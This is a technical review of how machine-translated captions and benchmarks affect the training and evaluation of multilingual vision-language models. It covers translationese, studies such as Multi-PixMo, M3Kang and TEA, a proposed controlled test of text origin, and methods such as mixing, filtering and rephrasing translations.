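A caption can't mention everything in a picture, so a captioning model can learn what to mention from the habits of the people who wrote its training captions. Ye and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning seven copies of GIT, an image-captioning model, on the same 1,800 XM3600 pictures. Each copy was trained on captions originally written in a different language. GPT-4 had translated all the captions into English, so every copy produced English captions.

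They scored the output on other pictures with SPICE, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether two captions mention the same objects, attributes and relations. The table compares each copy with the one trained on captions by English speakers.

| Original language of the test captions | Trained on captions from that language | Trained on captions by English speakers |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.181 | 0.142 |
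| German | 0.153 | 0.124 |
| Russian | 0.159 | 0.120 |
| Chinese | 0.124 | 0.114 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.129 |
| Korean | 0.159 | 0.130 |

For all six languages, the copy trained on captions from that language did better on it than the English-trained copy. It was also the best of the seven copies for every language except Chinese, where the copies trained on French and Russian captions did slightly better. Since XM3600 had so few writers per language, the models may partly have learned the habits of individual writers.

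Traces of the source language in GPT-4's translations could also have helped. Ye and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a caption's original language from a vector representing its meaning. It was right 16.4 percent of the time, against 14.3 percent for guessing. But such vectors may miss the small grammatical words that revealed the source language in Koppel and Ordan's study. SPICE mainly compares what captions mention, which is a better reason to think that content matters.

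This experiment does not compare native and translated captions for training a model that writes in a language such as German. Older work suggests that native captions are better for this purpose too. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies from 2016 and 2017 in which translated captions were less effective than manually written ones for training captioning models.

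Developers without native captions can translate English captions before training, or train the model in English and translate its output. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite a study of Chinese captions in which translating before training worked better. Both methods keep the English writers' choices, so a street organ that English writers called an "unusual looking vehicle" would not be called a street organ in the translation either.

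### Encoders trained on web captions or on translations

Developers of multilingual image-text encoders can collect captions from web pages in many languages or translate English ones. SigLIP 2, from Google DeepMind, and Meta CLIP 2 rely mainly on web captions. Many of these were written by people in their own language, but some come from pages that websites machine-translated. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) attributes the model's much better multilingual understanding to a more diverse mixture of training data.

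In *mCLIP*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2023) instead connected the English CLIP to a multilingual text encoder. They trained the basic version on English captions and a second version, mCLIP+, on captions machine-translated into Czech, French, German and Japanese. Without fine-tuning, mCLIP+ outscored mCLIP by 30.9 points in French, 19.5 in Japanese, 19.2 in Czech and 14.2 in German. It also gained 8.8 points in Chinese and about 5 in English, although it had no translated captions in those languages. Part of the improvement must therefore come from other changes, such as more images and additional parallel text in 100 languages.

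Translation also makes it cheap to cover many languages. In *NLLB-CLIP*, Visheratin (2023) trained an encoder on a budget of $1,000, using 106,246 pictures with captions in 201 languages, translated from English. The encoder was comparable to the best models of the time and did significantly better in low-resource languages (those with little training data).

Collecting captions from the web has not solved the problem for these languages. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer encoders on 1,000 XM3600 pictures. The table shows how often the encoders ranked the right caption first for a picture.

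| Encoder | English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean | Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Meta CLIP 2 | 78.1 | 44.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 63.3 | 21.7 |

Each of the five low-resource languages makes up between 0.001 and 0.267 percent of WebLI-100B, a very large collection of pictures and text from the web. Even a collection of this size may therefore have too few captions in these languages.

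To locate the weakness, Han and colleagues intervened in the text encoder, which passes a caption through a series of layers and ends with one vector for the whole caption. Three layers before the end, they replaced the vector for each Swahili caption with the one for an English caption of the same picture. Accuracy in Meta CLIP 2 rose from 22.1 to 69.1 percent, about the same as for English. Vectors from unrelated English captions made the results worse, so the improvement depended on the caption's content and not just its language. The remaining layers can evidently match a good representation to a picture, but the earlier layers do not produce one from Swahili.

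Han and colleagues then retrained only the first few layers, using captions machine-translated into the 11 languages. In the low-resource languages, accuracy on native captions rose by 9.6 points in one encoder and 17.1 in the other. For languages with so few web captions, the benefit of more text seems to outweigh the drawbacks of translation.

How much detail the caption writers include also affects comparisons between languages. In Meta CLIP 2, English scored 69.4 percent, while the other five high-resource languages averaged 79.8. This is probably because the English captions in XM3600 contain less detail, rather than because the model handles English worst. According to Ye and colleagues, the English captions mention fewer objects and attributes than those in any of the six other languages they studied. A short, general caption fits several pictures, so it is harder to match to the right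 one even if the model interprets every word correctly.

Captions in several languages can make up for this. When Han and colleagues averaged the vectors of all six captions in high-resource languages for each picture, Meta CLIP 2's accuracy rose from 78.1 to 95.5 percent. The captions may contribute different details, but averaging also cancels out random errors, which could explain part of the gain.

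None of these results shows whether web captions or translations are better for training. SigLIP 2, Meta CLIP 2, NLLB-CLIP and mCLIP differ in their training images, text encoders, languages and amount of training, and comparing the finished models directly would not remove those differences. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) compares SigLIP 2 with NLLB-SigLIP, which combines the NLLB text encoder with a SigLIP image encoder, but it tests them on machine translations corrected by native speakers.

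### Translating captions into English

Translation can also improve a model in English. Nguyen and colleagues started with 128 million pictures with captions from the web, about a third of which were captioned in English. They translated all the captions into English with NLLB and used a filtering model to select pictures whose captions fit them well. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different selections, each for the same number of steps.

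The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, and the average score on 38 tests. All the tests that involve language are in English.

| Training data | Picture-caption pairs | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 16.0 million | 28.3 | 32.7 |
| Web captions in all languages | 25.6 million | 31.6 | 35.0 |
| The same pictures with translated captions | 25.6 million | 30.4 | 33.1 |
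| A new selection made after translation | 25.6 million | 32.9 | 35.9 |
| The web-caption selection and the new selection together | 51.2 million | 33.6 | 36.1 |

Replacing the captions with translations while keeping the same pictures lowered both scores. Nguyen and colleagues suspect translation errors, since web captions are often disconnected phrases or mix several languages. The gain appeared only when they filtered the collection again after translation. The filter had favored English captions, so many more pictures from non-English web pages passed once their captions were translated. The old and new selections shared only about two-thirds of their pictures.

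The improvement therefore came from new pictures and descriptions, and it outweighed the harm from translation. It lasted when Nguyen and colleagues trained for ten times as long. ImageNet accuracy was then 41.4 percent with web captions, 42.7 percent with the new selection and 45.6 percent with both.

MAUVE is a score that approaches 1 when two collections of text are alike. English captions scored 0.890 against English captions that had gone through the translation model, so the model changed the wording somewhat. Captions from English and non-English pages scored only 0.616 against each other, although both had gone through the same model. But the captions described different pictures, so this larger difference reflects what people post online as well as how they describe it.

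The direction of translation matters because a translated caption keeps the content of the original. If a Dutch caption mentions a street organ, its English translation can teach an English model about street organs. A Dutch translation of the English caption about an unusual vehicle cannot teach a Dutch model about them. Developers of English models can also add translated captions to a large supply of original ones, as Nguyen and colleagues did in their best result, while developers working in Swahili may have little except translations.

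Developers can also translate captions from languages other than English. Two of the five German writers recognized the street organ too, so for a photograph like this one, a Dutch developer might do better to translate from German.

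## Why translated benchmarks can hide the loss

A benchmark should predict how well a model will work for its users. Korean users write their questions directly in Korean, so a benchmark of questions translated into Korean can overestimate or underestimate how well a model will work for them, depending on the model's training text.

The invented scores from the two-by-two test show how this happens. The model trained on original text scored 80 on original questions and 70 on translated ones, while the model trained on translations scored 75 and 73. A developer who has only the translated benchmark sees 73 against 70 and picks the second model. The users write original text, on which that model is five points worse. In the additive model, the lead of the model trained on original text is:

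lead on original questions = A(O, O) − A(M, O) = a + c

lead on translated questions = A(O, M) − A(M, M) = a − c

Here a is the general harm from translated training text and c is the benefit of matching origins. The second lead is negative whenever c is larger than a. The extra difficulty of translated questions, b, appears in neither line because it lowers both scores equally. A developer can therefore make the translations easier to understand without making the comparison fairer.

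Heredia and colleagues found such a reversal in Basque. Training on original English gave the best accuracy on original Basque but nearly the worst on machine-translated Basque. Qiu and colleagues warn that only test data free of translations can reveal whether a model has fit to translationese, and they consider machine-translated tests especially risky.

A benchmark can also overstate the loss, as XNLI did for XLM-R. If its English questions are original and its Korean ones are translations, the model trained on original text would look ten points worse in Korean even if it knew both languages equally well. *JMMMU* (Onohara, Miyai et al., 2024) translated questions on subjects such as mathematics from the English benchmark MMMU into Japanese. Many models scored lower in Japanese, a drop the paper calls "purely attributable to language variation". But only the Japanese questions are translations,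 so part of the drop may come from translation rather than from the change of language.

### The same models on native and translated tests

The most detailed comparison uses text-only models. In *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied instruction tuning, which trains a language model on example requests and responses. For each of Spanish, Russian and Chinese, they fine-tuned one copy of each model on examples written by native speakers. They fine-tuned two more copies on the same number of examples translated from English, one using Google Translate and the other using the language model Command R. The training sets were small, with 423 examples in Russian and about 3,900 in each of the other two languages.

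The table averages the scores of the four largest of their eight models, which have between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

| Test | Text origin | Native training | Command R translations | Google translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA (Russian questions about articles) | Original | 33.3 | 32.6 | 28.9 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | Original | 58.0 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| MT-MMLU (exam questions) | Machine translation | 49.2 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
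| MGSM (school mathematics) | Human translation | 33.9 | 32.5 | 34.5 |
| XQuAD (finding an answer in a text) | Human translation | 29.8 | 22.3 | 21.0 |

Scores on MT-MMLU and MGSM hardly differ between the three kinds of training text, so a developer who used only these two benchmarks would conclude that translated instructions are good enough. XQuAD is also translated, yet it shows the largest gap. Chen and colleagues think the type of answer matters too, since the model has to write out its answer in XQuAD but only chooses an option in MT-MMLU.

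Results on open-ended questions fit the pattern even less well. Chen and colleagues used 50 translated and 50 original questions per language, with other language models as judges. Native training had its largest advantage on the *translated* questions with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. In that setting, the largest model scored 204 out of 250 after native training and 153 or 140 after training on translations. Native training had no advantage on the original questions. The judges may have learned from translated text, which could bias their scoring and make even a native test misleading.

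The native and translated training examples also differ in content. To separate content from wording, Chen and colleagues translated the native examples into English and back. On CMMLU, the four largest models averaged 58.0 when trained on the original native examples, 56.7 on the Command R round-trip versions and 57.1 on the Google ones. The harm on native input, A(O, O) − A(M, O), was therefore about one point. The different content of the English examples lowered scores by another one to two points. On the Russian test, round-trip translation lowered scores by two to three points, but that estimate is rough because there were only 423 training examples.

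Chen and colleagues also tested the models on professional translations of the MMLU questions and found scores very similar to those on the machine translations. They conclude that good machine translation can match professional translation for building tests. However, both versions are translations of the same English questions, so similar scores do not show that either version predicts results on questions originally written in Spanish or Chinese.

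Comparisons are rougher for vision-language models because the pictures and the task change along with the text. Qiu and colleagues list five models fine-tuned on English, which rank in the same order on xGQA (human translations) and MaRVL (original text): TD-MML, UC2, M3P, xUNITER and mUNITER. Only the first two learned from machine-translated captions, so there is no sign that the translated benchmark improved their rank. But all five MaRVL scores are between 53 and 60 percent, not far above guessing, and none of the models had trained on translated questions, which would resemble the xGQA test most closely.

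The order is less stable among newer models. In *Centurio*'s results, InternVL 2.5 is 17 points behind Qwen2-VL on xGQA but 11 points ahead on CVQA and 3 ahead on MaRVL. Text origin is only one possible reason, since xGQA requires answers in English, while the other two tests only require the model to choose an option.

JMMMU has a second part with new questions on Japanese subjects, and some models that do well on the translated part do badly on the new questions. Onohara and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to weak knowledge of Japanese culture. But the two parts cover different subjects, so the results cannot show whether the wording also contributed.

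Developers still use machine-translated tests to compare models. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) ranks five small vision-language models on benchmarks that GPT-4.1-mini translated from English into nine languages. On one of these, MMBench, LFM2-VL-3B averages 75.8 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-3B averages 74.3 percent. Round-trip training raised xGQA scores by about the same 1.5 points, so LFM2-VL-3B could lead simply because its training text is closer to GPT-4.1-mini's wording.

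### Multi-PixMo and MEVBench

In April 2026, Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues at the company Villanova.ai released a training corpus and a set of benchmarks in *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models*. Both depend on machine-made text and cover English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The corpus, Multi-PixMo, has 2.8 million examples, 40 percent of them in English.

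Only part of the Multi-PixMo corpus is translation in the strict sense. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-235B produced the text in three ways. It wrote captions in each language from the picture and the transcript of a spoken English description. It translated questions that people had written in English, then answered them using the picture. For charts and diagrams, it wrote questions and answers directly in the target language.

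MEVBench consists of translations of five English test sets. Gemini models translated MMBench and AI2D (questions about diagrams). GPT-4.1-mini translated ScienceQA, POPE (questions about whether an object is in the picture) and MME (a mix of yes-or-no tasks). Translating the training and test text with different models should reduce the effect of patterns specific to one model, but not of patterns that several language models share.

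Baiamonte and colleagues trained one copy of each of three models on English data and another on the multilingual data. Neither copy was trained on the chart and diagram data. The table shows how much higher the multilingual copy scored, averaged over the four languages other than English.

| Test | LLaMA3-3B | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (points) | +2.0 | 0.0 | +6.3 |
| MMBench (points) | +1.5 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
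| POPE (points) | +1.4 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| MME (total score) | −197.5 | −16.5 | +143.7 |

All three models improved on only one of these four tests, MMBench, though the paper calls the benefit consistent. The MME scores are also unreliable. The appendix gives the English-trained Qwen3-4B 1,557.7 in English and 326.6 in German, but the paper's main table gives 1,510.4 for the same German score. The appendix suggests that some models gave malformed answers in German.

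The largest gains may have little to do with language. LLaMA3-8B, which gained 6.3 points on AI2D in the other languages, also gained 5.4 points in English. According to the paper, the English-only copies learned from the original PixMo data, while Qwen3-VL had rewritten even the English part of Multi-PixMo. The rewritten English texts are 30 to 40 percent shorter than the originals. A model that has learned to give short answers may do better on tests that accept only a letter or a "yes".

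Training and test text match most closely on a part of Multi-PixMo that Baiamonte and colleagues held out for testing. Qwen3-VL generated both the training answers and the reference answers, and the metric, BERTScore, measures how similar a model's answer is to the reference. On questions about pictures, multilingual training raised Qwen3-4B's average from 89.1 to 91.2 and its English score from 89.1 to 91.9. Baiamonte and colleagues suggest that the other languages had a regularizing effect, keeping the model from fitting its English data too closely. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to write like Qwen3-VL.

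In these results, Multi-PixMo helps some models answer translated questions, usually by a small amount, but the results do not show how much of that gain an Italian or French speaker would notice. An easy first check would be to run the same trained models on CVQA's native Spanish questions.

### What quality checks catch

Baiamonte and colleagues had two expert annotators per language check samples of Multi-PixMo. The annotators judged at least 95 percent of the translated questions accurate and natural. Checks for other recent test sets range from a fully automatic filter to new questions written by native speakers.

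Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), in *M3Kang*, started with 1,747 problems from a Catalan edition of the Kangaroo mathematics contest. They translated them into English, reviewed the whole English version by hand and removed 42 mistranslations. They then extended the set to 108 languages, too many for human review, and filtered the translations automatically. Several systems translated each problem back, and the best result became its quality score:

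quality = maxₖ chrF( source, backₖ(translation) )

Here backₖ is the k-th back-translation system, and chrF measures how many short character sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the maximum keeps a good translation from being rejected because one system made a mistake. Torres-Camps and colleagues kept translations that scored at least 0.625, which left 111,198 of roughly 189,000 possible combinations of problem and language. They also offer a stricter selection with a threshold of 0.85.

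Filtering translations by how closely their back-translations match the original English finds many mistranslations, but it can also favor translationese. "It is raining heavily" can be correctly translated into German as the literal *Es regnet stark* or the more colloquial *Es gießt*. When translated back into English, the first is almost unchanged, but the second may become "It is pouring" and score much lower. A stricter threshold would remove more of these colloquial translations.

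M3Kang avoids the common problem of comparing original English text with translated text in other languages, because its English version is also a translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.4 percent in English and averaged 75.6 percent over the tested languages, while the open model Kimi-Thinking scored 50.5 and 40.7 percent. The gap between languages is evidently large for some models even when both versions are translations.

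Human revision can remove more of the literal wording. Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues built SEA-AYA (*Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, 2026) from 135 questions in an existing benchmark. Annotators revised rough machine translations of the questions in Thai, Malay, Filipino, Tamil, Chinese and Burmese. Their guidelines were to write text that a native speaker would find natural, and to avoid overly literal machine phrasing and word-for-word translations of idioms.

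An editor who starts from a draft still tends to keep whatever is acceptable. Professionals corrected the Basque translations in XNLIeu, for example, but translate-train had a larger advantage on those translations than on original Basque. MaXM's raters had even less reason to change the wording, since Changpinyo and colleagues told them to leave a question unchanged if it made sense and suited the picture.

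This could affect a conclusion drawn from MaXM. Changpinyo and colleagues compared their own model, Simple MPT, which they trained on machine-translated questions, with BLIP-2, which received the test questions in English translation. BLIP-2 scored 48.7 percent on the English questions and Simple MPT scored 36.6, but Simple MPT was ahead in four of the other six languages. The researchers suggest that training on translated data may work better than translating the test questions. Simple MPT's lead might be smaller on questions that native speakers wrote. The scoring also required an exact match with a reference answer, which was hard for BLIP-2 because its answers were machine-translated back from English. With CIDEr, which gives credit for partial matches, BLIP-2 overtook Simple MPT in Thai.

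Cahyawijaya and colleagues also made a set without translation, SEA-VL VQA. A native speaker wrote each of its roughly 1,100 questions while looking at a picture from Southeast Asia, and two others reviewed the question. Native speakers wrote CVQA's questions in a similar way.

| Test set | Source of the wording | What the check removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3Kang | Machine translation | Translations that return to the source poorly | Literal wording |
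| MaXM | Machine translation, with human rewriting of awkward questions | Errors and obvious awkwardness | Acceptable machine wording |
| SEA-AYA | Human revision of machine drafts | Errors and literal phrasing | Traces of the draft, and the content of the English source |
| SEA-VL VQA, CVQA | Native speakers | Unclear or unsuitable questions | Differences in pictures and topics from other tests |

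Checking translations for errors in meaning cannot remove artifacts, because an artifact by definition preserves the meaning. Grammar checks miss many of them too. Before choosing translation systems for their training data, Cahyawijaya and colleagues had people rate four systems' translations of 100 English captions into five Southeast Asian languages. In 18 of the 20 combinations of system and language, the average rating was lower for naturalness than for grammar, and in the other two the averages were equal.

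Even a naturalness check covers only one text at a time, so it cannot reveal that a translation system always chooses the same one of two equally natural words. In Valentini and colleagues' study, Gemini's German similarly passed a native reader's check but not a classifier's.

### A test that isolates text origin

Native questions avoid the wording problem but usually cover different subjects. The guidelines for SEA-VL VQA required questions about things such as traditional dress, food or religious practices, and excluded simple questions about color or number. SEA-AYA includes charts, documents and screenshots. A model that knows little about Burmese ceremonies could therefore do better on SEA-AYA even if the wording has no effect. Torres-Camps and colleagues list several comparable test sets, and none of those made without translation has the same questions in every language. Matching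 questions are usually produced by translation, so they are not all originally written in the language being tested.

A fair test would keep the picture, the content of the question and the answer the same, and vary only where the wording comes from. For Korean, it could work as follows:

1. A researcher marks an object in each picture, decides what to ask about it (such as its color or position) and records the answer.
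2. Two Korean speakers each write the question in Korean, and an English speaker writes it in English. None of them sees the others' wording.
3. Two or more machine translation systems and a professional translator turn the English question into Korean.
4. Other Korean speakers answer every version from the picture without knowing its origin. The researchers keep the questions for which all versions get the same answer.
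5. Each model answers every version with identical answer options.

The second Korean question is the control for paraphrase, and using several translators shows whether the effect belongs to one system.

This design needs no new training, so researchers could apply it to finished models. For two models, 1 and 2, with accuracy on original questions (O) and translated ones (M), the bias of the translated benchmark is:

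bias = [A₁(M) − A₂(M)] − [A₁(O) − A₂(O)]

A bias of zero means the translated questions give the same lead as the original ones. To learn whether training on translations causes a bias, the researcher should compare two models that differ only in their training text. The test would not measure missing content, because the researcher decides what each question is about.

It would also need many questions. Let n₁ be the number that a model answers correctly only in the original wording, n₂ the number that it answers correctly only in translation, and N the total:

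difference = (n₁ − n₂) / N

standard error ≈ √(n₁ + n₂) / N

Suppose that N is 2,000, n₁ is 170 and n₂ is 130. The difference is 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.9, so it is just large enough to distinguish from chance. With about 300 questions, as MaXM has in each language, the same rates would give a standard error of 2.2 points, and the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing two models adds uncertainty.

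Researchers could build a simpler version from CVQA, which already has a human English translation of every native question. Cahyawijaya and colleagues report that Gemma-3 scored 66.4 percent with the local-language questions and 68.0 with the English ones, but the two sets differ in language as well as in whether they were translated. Machine-translating the English versions back into the local languages would keep the language fixed. With CVQA's 10,374 questions and the same rates as above, the standard error would be about 0.4 points. That is small enough to detect a two-point effect averaged over all 31 languages, but not in a typical single language, which has only about 330 questions.

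## Ways to reduce the effect and how well they work

### Training on original and translated text together

Developers can train a model on both original and translated text. In *Translation Deserves Better*, training on round-trip questions alone raised accuracy on translated questions but lowered it on original English. The researchers therefore tried a mixture in which every GQA question appears twice, once in its original wording and once after round-trip translation through German. They also tried a tagged version, which puts a special marker before every translated question, both in training and in use. Both mixtures have twice as many examples, so the researchers halved the training schedule to keep the comparison fair. The table gives the average accuracy of the twelve models.

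| Training questions | Original English | Google's translations from seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.91 | 51.82 |
| Round-trip | 55.13 | 53.14 |
| Mixed | 56.52 | 53.86 |
| Mixed and tagged | 56.67 | 53.73 |

Mixing gave the best result on translated questions and lowered the score on original English by only 0.39 points. It raised scores in all seven languages, with gains ranging from 1.06 points in Portuguese, where round-trip training alone gained almost nothing, to 3.26 in Russian.

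A model trained only on round-trip questions is not trained on GQA's original phrasing, and it learns from the translation system's mistakes. Training on a mixture of original and round-trip questions keeps the original phrasing and pairs every garbled question with a correct one. The model must also give the same answer to both wordings, so a clue that appears in only one of them is less useful.

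Tagging made almost no difference, probably because the model can already recognize most translated questions. A classifier could usually identify them from the text alone. Tags are also less suited to translate-train, where all the Korean training text would have a tag but a Korean user's question would not. The model would have to learn what a missing tag means from English and apply that to Korean.

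Mixing can also help when two kinds of data teach different skills. *Beyond English* (2026) studies models that control a robot from a camera image and a written instruction. Fine-tuning the underlying vision-language model on multilingual visual questions before the robot training improved results in other languages but worsened them in English. Training on the questions and the robot data together worked better for multilingual instructions than training on one after the other, perhaps because the model forgets some of what it learned from the questions when the robot training comes separately.

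### Making original text resemble translations

Mixing requires original text in the language the model reads. In translate-test that language is English, and original English text is plentiful. In translate-train, the developer may have only machine-translated text in, for example, Korean, although the users will write original Korean. *Translate-Train Embracing Translationese Artifacts* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proposed learning the difference between original and translated text in English, where both are available, and applying it to other languages.

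This approach can work only if translation leaves similar traces in different languages. That was tested with a classifier trained on original English text and the same text translated into another language and back. The classifier recognized translated text with 96.6 percent accuracy in English and, without further training, 77 to 91 percent in eight other languages. The two English versions had the same content, so it could not have learned to rely on topic.

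Their method, TEA, answers questions about a written passage in three steps:

1. The multilingual language model XLM-R converts the text into vectors.
2. If the text is original, an extra layer called the projection shifts its vectors to where those of a translation would be. Translated text skips this step.
3. A final layer finds the answer in the passage.

The training loss has three parts:

loss = answer errors on original English + answer errors on translated text + Σ ( 1 − cos( P(x), x′ ) )

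Here P(x) is the projected vector of an original English text, and x′ is the vector of the same text after translation into German and back. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so the third part trains the projection to imitate the effect of translation. In use, the model applies the projection it learned from English to a Korean question.

Making original text look translated brings it closer to the final layer's training data, which is mostly translations. Yu and colleagues also tried projecting translations toward original text, which worked slightly less well.

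They tested TEA on TyDi QA, which has original text in every language. The table gives averages over eight languages other than English. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

| Training method | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary translate-train | 56.2 | 73.2 |
| Tags that mark text origin | 56.5 | 73.2 |
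| Mixed text first, then original English only | 57.6 | 73.3 |
| Penalty for vectors that reveal text origin | 57.6 | 73.7 |
| TEA | 58.6 | 74.7 |
| TEA with the projection reversed | 57.9 | 74.1 |

Adding the round-trip English to ordinary translate-train raised exact match only to 56.6, so extra data does not explain the gain. Scores varied little with the pivot language, from 57.6 for Chinese to 58.8 for Scottish Gaelic.

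Results varied widely between languages. Exact match rose by 8.0 points in Swahili and 5.6 in Bengali but fell by 1.5 in Arabic and 1.1 in Indonesian. Yu and colleagues suggest that the method helps most where translation is poor, so part of the benefit may come from handling translation errors rather than artifacts.

TEA is promising for vision-language models because it improved results on original text, but those experiments involved no images. Its projection is also trained on English that was translated into German and back, while the Korean training text was translated from English. Koppel and Ordan's "dialects" of translationese suggest that the traces of translation in the two will match only in part.

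In *Using Machine Translation to Augment Multilingual Classification*, King (2024) tried a simpler way to align original and translated text in a model that predicts the star ratings of Amazon reviews in six languages. King added a loss that rewards the model for giving a review and its translation similar vectors, much as CLIP learns to match captions with pictures.

The benefit was small, and its size differs between King's tables. The summary table shows gains of 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points on original reviews in languages for which the model had only translated training text. The detailed results imply gains of about 1 to 2 points in five languages and a drop of 0.7 points in Chinese. The training loss also brings different languages closer together, so the gain may have little to do with whether the text was original or translated.

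### Filtering out failed translations

Some machine translations are too poor to be worth keeping. For TD-MML, Qiu and colleagues scored every translated caption for the two most common failures, repeated words and untranslated English:

repetition = 1 − (different words / total words)

copying = BLEU( English caption, translation )

A high BLEU score here means that the system left much of the English unchanged.

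One English caption describes a seamless floral damask pattern. Its Swahili translation repeats *mifano ya* ("examples of") nine times and ends with another *mifano*. Only two of the 19 words are distinct, so the repetition score is 1 − 2/19, or 0.89. The filter removed the caption because the score was above 0.5, the limit for all languages. It also removed a Chinese translation for copying, because "over garment" and "cute fall" were still in English.

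Qiu and colleagues set the limits after inspecting 2,000 sentences in each language. They used separate copying limits for Indo-European languages in the Latin script, other languages in the Latin script, and languages in other scripts. Filtering kept over 95 percent of the captions in most languages, but 85.2 percent in Korean, 76.6 percent in Japanese and only 54.6 percent in Tamil. It therefore removes the most text from languages that the translation system handles badly, which may already have little training data.

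Filtering had no consistent effect on fine-tuning. When the researchers tested two models on MaRVL and xGQA, filtering the translations raised two of the four scores and lowered the other two, all by less than half a point. They point out that the English text for these tasks is much cleaner than web captions, so the filter had less to remove. The paper calls filtering crucial but does not compare pretraining on filtered captions with pretraining on unfiltered ones.

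These two scores cannot detect a fluent mistranslation such as "French media". The quality estimates that Viveiros and colleagues used for TowerVision can catch subtler errors, but neither kind of filter removes translationese.

Developers can also filter the English text before translating it. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) describes choosing 15,000 image-text pairs by length and annotation quality, with a preference for simple sentences, and then translating them into nine languages with GPT-5.1. Simple sentences are easier to translate correctly, but a model trained on them gets less practice with complex ones, and translation already tends to simplify text.

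### Giving less weight to mistranslated words

A filter discards a whole caption, including any correctly translated words. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Lingual Cross-Modal Retrieval with Noise-Robust Learning*, instead keep the caption and reduce the influence of words that seem wrong. In one example, an English caption describes people on horses trying to rope a cow. Google Translate turned the verb "rope" into a Chinese noun meaning "string". Ordinary retrieval training would still pull the faulty caption's vector toward the video's vector.

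During training, the model compares each English word with every part of the Chinese sentence and gives more weight to the parts that match. For "rope", the two characters of the wrong noun get weights of only 0.08 and 0.05, while the two characters for "attempt" get 0.27 and 0.23. The model then combines the weighted parts into a cleaner representation of the Chinese caption.

This cleaner representation serves as a teacher, and the model learns to match the plain Chinese caption with videos as the teacher does. It also learns to give similar vectors to the original English caption and a back-translation of the Chinese one. The model cannot use the teacher after training because a user's query comes without an English version.

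Wang and colleagues report better retrieval than earlier methods on two video datasets and one image dataset. For one of the video datasets, people translated the test captions into Chinese, so that result does not show how the method performs on captions originally written in Chinese.

The method targets translation errors but could make translationese worse. A natural translation often has no word-for-word match with the English. If its words receive low weights for that reason, the teacher will favor literal captions.

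### Rewriting translations with a language model

Another option is to repair translations before training. Dash and colleagues did this for Aya Vision, starting from about 2.29 million English examples:

1. A vision-language model rewrote the English answers in more detail, using the picture, the question and the original answer. A language model then checked the new answers and rejected 3.2 percent.
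2. NLLB translated samples of the result into 22 languages.
3. The language model Command R+ received each English text with its translation and rephrased the translation.

The first step raised the average length of the English answers from 14.2 to 100.1 words. Their score on MTLD, a measure of vocabulary variety that depends less on text length than the type-token ratio does, rose from 11.0 to 61.2. But a language model had now written the English answers before they were translated, so even a perfect translation would carry the model's style and choice of details into the other languages.

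Dash and colleagues measured the effect of rephrasing with a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. This version is a neural network, trained on human ratings, that predicts a translation's quality from the source text and the translation, usually as a number between 0 and 1. The average score rose from 0.7455 to 0.8293, or by 11.24 percent.

| Language | NLLB translation | After rephrasing |
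|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 0.4436 | 0.7997 |
| Simplified Chinese | 0.6612 | 0.8216 |
| Japanese | 0.7271 | 0.8596 |
| German | 0.7876 | 0.8275 |
| Hindi | 0.7001 | 0.7124 |

NLLB did especially badly in Traditional Chinese, which raises the average gain. Without it, the gain would be about 0.07 instead of 0.08.

COMET gives high scores to accurate, fluent translations, but it does not measure whether a collection of German texts has the vocabulary and grammar of original German. The rephrasing instructions may also preserve some translationese, because they call for natural, fluent text that stays close to the English in structure, and structure carried over from the source language is one of the main traces of translation.

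Some errors remained after rephrasing in the paper's examples. In a description of a heart diagram, NLLB failed to translate "mitral valve" into Chinese, and the rephrased version has "center of the heart" instead. In a Hindi description of an old kitchen, signs of "wear" became signs of wearing clothes. The rephrased Hindi also left out the stained countertop and the old wallpaper.

Dash and colleagues tested whether better data led to better answers. They trained one model on existing open data and another on their new mixture, with the same amount of data and training. A judge compared each model's answers with Pangea's. The model trained on existing data won 40.9 percent of the comparisons, and the one trained on the new mixture won 58.1 percent.

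The experiment does not show how much of this 17-point gain came from the rephrasing, because the new mixture also differs in its English answers, its languages and its balance of tasks. The judge was a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rather than speakers of the languages. The test questions were machine-generated in English and translated with Google Translate, although people checked both the questions and the translations.

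Results for the finished model suggest that the advantage is mainly in how it writes. The smaller Aya Vision model won 70.3 percent of its comparisons with Pangea on these open-ended questions. On CVQA, where native speakers wrote the questions and a model only has to choose an answer, the same Aya Vision model scored 61.9 percent and Pangea 60.5.

Other experiments support rewriting more directly, at least for text. Polishing by GPT-4 removed much of the translationese in Li and colleagues' study. In Lin and colleagues' study, however, more natural wording helped models only with the most awkward Chinese questions, so a developer might do better to rewrite only the most awkward translations.

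### Letting the translator see the picture

A translation system that receives only text cannot determine whether the German word *Uhr* means a clock or a watch, but one that also receives the picture often can. *Translation Deserves Better* leaves translation with pictures to future work. Baiamonte and colleagues used a form of it for the captions in Multi-PixMo. Their vision-language model could use the picture to check or clarify the English description, but not to add anything new.

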